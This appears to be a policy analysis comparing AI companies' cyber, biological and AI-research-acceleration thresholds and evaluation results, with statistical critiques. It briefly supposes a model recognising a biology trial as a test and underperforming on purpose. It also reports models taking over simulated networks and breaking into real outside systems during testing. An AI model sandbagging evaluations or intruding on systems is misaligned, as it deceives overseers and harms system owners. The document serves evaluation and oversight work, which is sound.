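In AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, the model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. People often compare GPT-5.5's two complete runs out of ten with Mythos Preview's six out of ten, but those scores come from different rounds of testing.

| Reported in | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
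|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |

The April score for Mythos Preview comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anterola and colleagues take the April score for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's system card. Both May scores are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) dates that publication to mid-May.

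AISI attributes Mythos Preview's improvement to a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model. GPT-5.5 may also have changed, because The Decoder labels the OpenAI model in AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". Anterola and colleagues know about Mythos Preview's earlier score of three but use six because it is more recent. They compare it with GPT-5.5's April score of two, which makes the gap look like four runs, when it was one in April and three in May.

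The change of checkpoint is also a problem for regulators because a report written in April might understate the hacking skills of the version AISI tested in May under the same name.

### What ten runs can show

Even if GPT-5.5's two successes in ten runs and Mythos Preview's six in ten came from the same round, they would not establish how the models rank. Ten runs are too few to measure a model's true success rate precisely, meaning the share of runs it would complete if testers could repeat the exercise indefinitely. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. Both models could therefore have had a true rate of 40%, with the difference in their scores due to chance.

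Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, because two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. Fisher's exact test is a more direct check. It calculates the probability that chance would divide the eight successes in the twenty runs at least this unevenly between two equally capable models. That probability is about 17%, and researchers usually call a difference significant only when the probability is below 5%.

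By the same test, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the May scores of three and six about 37% of the time. The April scores of three and two are almost no evidence either way. More runs would have helped a lot. If each model had made 20 attempts with the same success rates as in the mixed comparison (4 of 20 and 12 of 20), chance would have produced such a gap only about 2% of the time.

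None of this shows that the models were equally capable. Mythos Preview did at least slightly better in both rounds, and in May it became the first model to complete a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, Anterola and colleagues list both models as completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, using the April figure for Mythos Preview.

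GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview performed almost equally on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. AISI expected only six of these tasks to take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed a limit on how much computing the model could use.

Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence in June, says that some sceptics considered GPT-5.5 on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Mythos Preview was probably somewhat more capable, especially in its May version, but a regulator would struggle to say by how much.

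### How the token budget changes the answer

AISI removed the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A larger token budget lets a model try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. In The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit and expected further improvement with more tokens.

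Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A company that stopped each run early could therefore truthfully report that its model never completed the exercise, but criminals with more money might let their runs continue.

Changing the token budget can also change the gap between models, because recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. A small budget therefore understates a new model's lead over an old one. Even a fixed budget favours models that use few tokens per step, so a ranking at 10 million tokens might not hold at 100 million.

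Mythos Preview went from three successes to six between AISI's two rounds. The token budget does not explain the increase, because both rounds allowed up to 100 million tokens. Luck might explain some of it, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37, the same as for the May comparison. However, the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests that the model had improved.

AISI uses a much smaller budget, 2.5 million tokens, when it measures progress over time on its shorter tasks. It admits that this understates what models can do, but without the limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a trend. The EU code asks developers to bring out a model's full ability, which requires generous budgets and the best available tools, but regulators need test conditions to stay the same from year to year if they want a consistent series. A developer would have to run separate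 tests for the two purposes.

Other parts of the setup matter as much as the budget. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks built on real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the top score on the full set was about 20%. They also report a score of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI tested on a subset using its own testing software. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models in the 2025 study, so some of the difference must be real progress, but the two percentages don't show how much came from the model and how much from the easier or better-equipped test.

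### A trigger that one success can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of shared minimum thresholds for cyber ability, starting with The Last Ones. A model would reach the lowest threshold, and need stronger safeguards, once the lower end of the exact confidence interval for its rate of complete runs was above zero. This rule is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky run. Every developer would use a budget of 100 million tokens, the same testing software and a number of runs fixed in advance.

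That last condition adds nothing, so any success satisfies the rule. A model with a true success rate of zero can never complete a run, so a single success proves that the rate is above zero. The lower end of the interval is also above zero, at about 0.25% after one success in ten runs and about 0.025% after one in a hundred.

The more runs a tester makes, the likelier it is that at least one succeeds:

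| True success rate | Chance of triggering in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

If two firms each had a model with a true rate of 5% and tested it ten times, there would be a 48% chance that only one of them had to add safeguards. With 30 runs each, the chance would fall to about 34%. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a firm from choosing when to stop, but Anterola and colleagues don't specify the number, and developers would have good reason to argue for a small one.

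A regulator might still want a trigger this sensitive because attackers can try again. Someone with 100 attempts and a model that succeeds 5% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once, as long as failed attempts didn't alert anyone. Anterola and colleagues also argue that a line between none and some is harder to dispute than a particular percentage. They base the trigger on the change from none to some, not on their separate estimate of expected harm. These are reasonable arguments for acting on a single success, but they make the confidence interval unnecessary.

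A regulator that wanted strong protection against lucky runs could require the lower end of the interval to be above 5%. A model would then need at least three successes in ten runs, or five in thirty, to trigger the rule. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger it only about 1% of the time in ten runs and 2% in thirty. But a model with a true rate of 20% would fail to trigger it about two-thirds of the time in ten runs and a quarter of the time in thirty. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below this threshold on its April score and crossed it on its May score.

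Models may also have been able to finish the exercise before the spring of 2026. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February, as failing all ten runs. But AISI notes on its April chart that only five of those runs went up to 100 million tokens. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time.

Claw Times, a little-known news site, reports that OpenAI had already classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber in February. If so, OpenAI's threshold applied to a model that would not have set off the proposed trigger, at least in the runs AISI made. A shared minimum can be looser than one company's existing practice, but replacing OpenAI's threshold with the trigger would then have lowered OpenAI's standard.

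In April 2026 the trigger would have applied to both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both companies had already added safeguards or limited access, so it would mainly have required what Anthropic had already chosen to do.

### From April to December 2026

The cyber thresholds have changed less than the models. OpenAI's legal framework has included cyber tiers since May. Anthropic's legal framework already had them, but its scaling policy still had no cyber threshold in July. Google DeepMind kept its cyber threshold when it revised its framework in April.

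In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and was available only to a few trusted partners. Epoch AI described Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. Two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic was therefore offering the public a slightly stronger model and relying on safeguards to block access to its most dangerous abilities.

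Any comparison with another company's model would depend on whether Anthropic tested Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Testing Fable 5 with its safeguards on would measure how well the safeguards work, while testing Mythos 5 would come closer to measuring what the model can do. If one company reported the first kind of result and a competitor reported the second, the competitor's model would look more dangerous even if the two models were identical.

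Later in the year, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its internal tests. This is good evidence of progress within Anthropic, but it does not show how the models compare with OpenAI's or Google's.

Models this strong would presumably complete The Last Ones often enough to set off the proposed trigger every time. The trigger could still serve as a minimum requirement for new developers, but it would no longer distinguish between the leading companies. Anterola and colleagues expected this and proposed higher thresholds for finding and exploiting real software flaws, and for attacking well-defended networks without human help. They suggest using CyberGym, which they consider far from solved, for the first of these. Their 20% figure is from 2025, though, so regulators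 would need newer scores before relying on it.

AISI is building harder simulations with active defences, which would be closer to OpenAI's "hardened targets". Its current simulations don't penalise a model for setting off security alerts, so a model that triggers them can score as well as one that avoids them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this year that their models broke into some real outside systems during testing. But nobody has published how many such systems the models tried and failed to enter, so regulators can't calculate success rates to compare.

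## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds: similar wording, different verdicts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree more about biological and chemical weapons than about cyberattacks. Each has a similarly worded threshold for models that could help people of modest skill or means cause mass harm with such weapons. But in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI treated new models as having reached their thresholds, while Google found that its new model had not. A regulator who relied on these verdicts alone would conclude that Google's model was the least dangerous, and could easily be wrong.

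### Who gets help, with what, and compared with what

Anterola and colleagues collected the wording in the table below. Anthropic calls its threshold CB-1, OpenAI calls its threshold High, and Google calls its threshold CBRN uplift level 1. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm, compared with some baseline.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
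| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Kind of weapon | Known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats | Whatever Google's "reference scenarios" include |
| What the help is for | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Creating it | Whatever the scenarios include |
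| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" help that "enables" them to create the threat | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |

Anterola and colleagues think these thresholds describe roughly the same danger, so companies could agree on a shared minimum more easily here than elsewhere. They also warn that the thresholds match only in their wording, and the details do differ in ways that could change a verdict.

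Google's threshold refers to the resources of the person a model helps, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's refer to the person's skill. An experienced virologist with a small budget is a low-resourced actor but not a novice. A model that helped only people like her might reach Google's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's threshold covers both making and deploying a weapon, so a model useful only for making one might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. But OpenAI's threshold requires the help to enable novices to create the threat, while Anthropic's "significantly help" could include help with which nearly everyone would still fail.

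As with its cyber threshold, Google would also have to estimate how many people try and how much damage they would do. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Doubling sounds significant, but it hardly "enables" anyone. If ten people tried each year and each success killed a million people, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, which Google might well consider severe. If nobody tried, it would add none. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones.)

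OpenAI's baseline is unusual because it is fixed to the tools available in 2021. Those tools did not include ChatGPT or its competitors, so a new model can count as dangerous even if it is no better than a free one, as with Google's cyber baseline. A company that names no baseline could compare its model with the free one instead and report much less uplift. The fixed date also makes it easier to track uplift over several years, since changes in the result cannot come from changes in the baseline.

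### The upper thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second, higher threshold for more advanced help. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches its threshold, CB-2, if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, from designing a new weapon to deploying it.

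A model that helped an expert develop a new agent but gave little help in deploying it might therefore reach Critical but not CB-2. It is hard to be more definite, because Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that OpenAI had not yet published specific tests for Critical. OpenAI may have done so since. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of company documents, recorded an OpenAI post on critical capabilities dated 1 September.

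Google had no published equivalent in mid-2026. If one of its models reached level 1, regulators could not tell from the label alone whether the model could help amateurs or rival the world's best specialists.

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026. The old version covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In its April system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic accepted that, read literally, this wording meant many models already gave such teams significant help. It argued that the literal reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic introduced the new wording in version 3.3 of its scaling policy and called it a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

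The change may soon have affected a verdict. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for the models it released in June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That sounds close to the old wording, though the old wording also required the potential for damage on an extreme scale. A regulator who listed Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts for 2026 would see "not reached" every time and might not notice that the threshold had changed during the year.

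### The verdicts

| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic treated it as having reached the lower threshold |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI treated it as High |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google found that it had not reached level 1 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic treated it as having reached the lower threshold but not the upper one |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI treated it as High |
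| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 | The same as for Opus 4.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic found that it had not reached the upper threshold |

Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4 was provisional. After tests that included trials of how much the model helped people, questioning by experts and long virology tasks, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It later called the stronger protections it switched on "a precautionary decision". In a report on those protections, Anthropic accepted that the possibility of AI helping people with such weapons was still uncertain and "not yet empirically established".

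OpenAI similarly acknowledged that it did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the definition of High, but treated it as High anyway. It did the same with GPT-5.5, and presented that model's biological tests as ruling out Critical.

Anthropic was still uncertain nearly a year after Opus 4, writing in the Opus 4.7 system card that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It repeated the point in slightly different words in the Mythos 5.1 card. Anthropic has the model, all the test results and the people who wrote the threshold, so a regulator with only the report is unlikely to do better. More testing would not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic considers the threshold too loosely specified.

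The November verdict on Mythos 5.2 comes from *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card. OpenAI and Google have also released models newer than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the verdicts on those two do not cover the companies' current models.

### How the burden of proof changes a verdict

Under precautionary classification, a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule this out. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards when a mistake could kill a great many people, because a developer that waits for proof may not get it until there is an attack. But the labels become misleading when they are compared with those of a developer that uses a different rule.

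Suppose Firm A and Firm B both set their threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate on a laboratory exercise, and they get the same trial result. In each trial, 8 of 100 novices succeeded without the model and 12 of 100 succeeded with it. The best estimate is a rise of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 12.

Firm A treats a model as having reached the threshold unless the evidence rules this out. The interval includes 10 points, so Firm A reports "treated as reached". Firm B requires evidence that the model has reached the threshold, so it reports "not reached".

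Now suppose Firm B tests a stronger model, and 17 of 100 novices succeed with it. The estimated rise is 9 points and the interval runs from about 0 to 18, so Firm B reports "not reached" again. This model is probably more dangerous than the one Firm A labelled, and a regulator who ranked the two by their labels would put them in the wrong order.

Firm A could also lose its label without changing its model. If it repeated the trial with 400 people in each group and saw the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 0 to 8 points, which would rule out a 10-point rise.

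Anthropic's policy is close to Firm A's rule. In the version that Anterola and colleagues examined, a developer should make "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase" in the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI seems to have used a similar rule for GPT-5. Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is harder to interpret. The model may have been less capable in biology, it may have fallen short of a threshold that requires severe expected harm, or Google may have wanted stronger evidence before concluding that the threshold had been reached. Bengio and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind was one of three companies that strengthened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. A "not reached" verdict from Google therefore need not mean that the company saw no reason for caution.

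### One label for very different models

A company that already has its strongest safeguards in place has less reason to keep measuring whether each new model crosses the threshold. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says it may spend less time on that question when the relevant safeguards already exist. This is a reasonable use of staff time, but it leaves regulators with less information.

The label now covers a wide range of models. Anthropic treats both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of its smaller models, as having the lower-threshold capabilities. It may also have applied the label to models that were below the threshold. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (September 2026), the company said that tests of its older models in 2025 showed they could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. Those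 models presumably include Opus 4.

Estimated risk can rise while the verdict stays the same. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk in the lower category as "very low but not negligible". Five months later, Anthropic itself described the risk for Mythos 5.1 as "low, but still not negligible". Safeguards can also fail without affecting any verdict on capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the company's biological safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026.

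A developer can also impose strict limits after a "not reached" verdict. Anthropic judged that its June model was below the upper threshold. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company still launched the public version with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos were still one model with different safeguards in November. A single capability verdict therefore covers two products that pose different risks.

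### The test results underneath

A regulator could ignore the labels and compare scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in 2025 that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to the paper, they are the only type of evaluation that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. One of the most common is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

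Even scores on a shared benchmark need to be compared carefully. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT. On the new version, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, but on the old one Opus 5 was ahead, by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't think the differences mean much, which is probably right. If two companies ran slightly different versions of the test, a regulator could learn almost nothing from a four-point gap between their models.

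High scores do not determine the verdict either. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT, where experts averaged about 0.22. It also exceeded the score that Anthropic considers notable on both longer virology tasks. Anthropic concluded from these results only that the model "may cross" the lower threshold.

Evidence on the upper threshold depends much more on human judgement. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. With so few raters, replacing one could noticeably change the result.

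Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 below the upper threshold mainly because the model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It gave much the same reason for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the verdict but calls the evidence thin. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the most important evaluations, and criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent check on its chemical and biological findings. It also says that one automated test may have understated the model's ability, because human participants had perhaps two to ten times the resources.

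By November the numbers had risen again. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the upper threshold, but asks what number would have put it above. Unless that number is set in advance, a regulator can see that Anthropic's models are improving but can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

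### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others, and see who does better. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

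Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, such as keeping cells alive and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without safety filters. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This doesn't show that the models helped, and it is only weak evidence that they didn't, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

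Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

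A figure like this has a stated baseline and a range of uncertainty, which a label like "treated as reached" lacks. Its baseline, the internet without AI, is also close to OpenAI's, the tools of 2021. Participants in the trial could use Opus 4 throughout, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. If either model had turned most novices into competent virologists, the trial would very probably have shown it. But it could easily have missed a smaller effect that still mattered, so it does not prove that the two companies were wrong to treat the thresholds as reached as a precaution.

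A regulator cannot use the result to rank the companies, because participants could switch freely between the companies' models. A trial designed to compare the companies would need many more people. Researchers would need roughly 430 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% success rate with one firm's model and a 10% success rate with another's.

Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models more effectively, but would also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as setting up a laboratory and acquiring materials. The trial included no experts, so it provides little evidence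 about the upper thresholds. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical minimum threshold for biological risk, but found that the public evidence was still too limited to support one.

The results of trials like this also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By April, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released much stronger models. An eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 that began the day Anthropic published the model's system card would have been in its fourth week when Opus 5.5 came out, and would have ended less than two weeks before Mythos 5.2 came out.

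## AI research automation, loss of control and capability trends across firms

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. If models took over most of this work, people would have less time to test each new model and to prepare for cyberattacks and new weapons. The models could also become harder to understand and control. Testers can give a model a hacking exercise, but they have no equivalent exercise for measuring the speed of a whole company's research, and most of the evidence about that speed is inside the company.

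### Pace, staff and judgement

Companies describe this danger both by how fast AI progress becomes and by whose work a model can do. In the table below, the pace thresholds for OpenAI and Google come from Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic's comes from a paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member. The thresholds based on whose work a model can do come from the companies' own frameworks.

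| Company and document | Pace of progress | Replacing or assisting staff | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Critical: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer. Critical: also a superhuman research agent | What counts as a generation, and how to value the help |
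| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | The model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | What counts as "substantially" |
| Anthropic, scaling policy, July 2026 | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Not part of this threshold; the May 2025 policy covered full automation of an entry-level remote researcher | Whether AI plausibly explains the speed-up |

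Google's pace threshold is almost entirely a matter of judgement, because one company might call a 30% speed-up substantial and another might wait for 300%. Anthropic gives a number, but the company can count progress it only expects, and AI need only be a plausible cause. This makes Anthropic's threshold easier to reach, which is sensible for an early warning.

Anterola and colleagues treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers as equivalent in extra progress because both can represent a gain of 12 months, though OpenAI's requires more advanced AI. At Anthropic's twice the normal pace, a company makes two years of progress in one. At OpenAI's five times the normal pace, sustained for three months, it makes 15 months of progress in those three.

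The two thresholds are not equivalent for a company that sustains a doubled rate of progress, because it would meet Anthropic's threshold but never OpenAI's. Anthropic may already be in this position. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

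According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in an early November stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. She thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If OpenAI were moving at the same pace, it could correctly report being far below its own pace threshold.

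Outsiders would struggle to settle the matter because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers with METR's conclusion and much less of the support for it.

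A pace threshold is also hard to compare with a staff threshold. If more computing power and better algorithms each account for half of a company's progress, the company has to improve its algorithms three times as fast to double its overall pace through research alone (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour and the square root of that computing power, tripling the rate through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

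Cotra's version of this calculation gives four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. So one company could tell a regulator that progress had doubled while another said its researchers were working ten times faster, and both could be describing the same situation.

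### A common test for acceleration

Anterola and colleagues proposed a single test in July 2026. A company would cross the threshold if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They took the figure from OpenAI's threshold because it is the least demanding for companies to accept.

The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Because it includes tests of varying difficulty, and its makers can add new ones, it remains useful after models have mastered some of them. The regulator fits a trend line to a company's past scores and then compares its newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier:

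speed-up = (points gained ÷ years between the releases) ÷ points gained per year in the baseline period

The baseline period has to stay fixed. If it moved forward each year, steady acceleration would keep raising the trend, and models might never exceed it.

Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card.

| Comparison | ECI scores | Days between releases | Points per year |
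|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Anthropic gained 16 points both times, but took less than half as long the second time. The speed-up is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175.

That verdict depends heavily on the baseline period. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and expect the later period to give a "somewhat higher" trend. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and nearly all of the baseline in the table comes after that date. If Anthropic's earlier trend was slower by the same proportion, its baseline would be about 8.6 points per year and the speed-up would be 5.1, just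 over the threshold. This check is rough because Epoch AI's figure covers the whole industry and Anthropic uses a different selection of benchmarks. Still, a regulator would have to choose the period before seeing the results.

Companies could also change the result by choosing when to release a model. A company that gained 30 points in 134 days would just reach the threshold if measured against Anthropic's baseline. If it held the model back for another 60 days, its measured speed-up would fall to about 3.5. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, though this might require an outside audit.

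The trigger also misses slower but sustained acceleration. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what the trigger requires, without setting it off.

Measurement error matters less, though it could change the result in a close case. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro's score is nearly seven points wide. Over three months, Anthropic's baseline gain would be about four points, and a gain at the threshold would be about 20 points.

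The calculation does not show what caused an acceleration. A company might just have bought far more chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for this, but they also point out that unusually fast progress increases other AI risks whatever its cause. That seems right, and it would mean regulators don't have to prove the cause, which they might not be able to do with the evidence companies share.

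A bigger problem is that the test measures past progress. The company made the measured gain before the new model was available to help with research, so by the time the model crosses the threshold, progress may already be speeding up further. The test is therefore suitable as a minimum that every company could accept, but it is a poor early warning.

### How trends get lost in submissions

When a company rewrites its framework, its own results can become hard to compare over time. Up to version 3.0 of its scaling policy, from February 2026, Anthropic judged acceleration against progress in 2018–2024. By April, the baseline was the pace Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and by July it was the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy.

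The last two baselines can produce different results for the same year. In a hypothetical case, a company gained 10 points per year before AI helped, would have gained 15 this year from extra chips alone, and actually gained 24. Its pace is 1.6 times the April baseline of 15 but 2.4 times the July baseline of 10. To compare results across the two baselines, a regulator would need the progress figures as well as the verdicts.

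Benchmarks also become unreliable once models are too capable for their tasks. On 8 May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks a model can complete half the time. Since that day, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

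The trouble had begun with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) put its estimate at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. So the model might have been barely better than its predecessor, which managed about five hours, or more than ten times better.

Changes in elicitation can be harder to spot. Anthropic measured in trials how much its models improved people's scores on biological protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, the latter just short of the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

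The new model may have been worse at this work, or it may have recognised the trial as a test and underperformed. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the drop could also be due to chance. A regulator who saw only the three results might conclude that the danger had peaked.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because one outside organisation tests several companies' models on the same tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. Each model gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, measured by the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

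A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The model cannot do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year. The leading models reached about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks.

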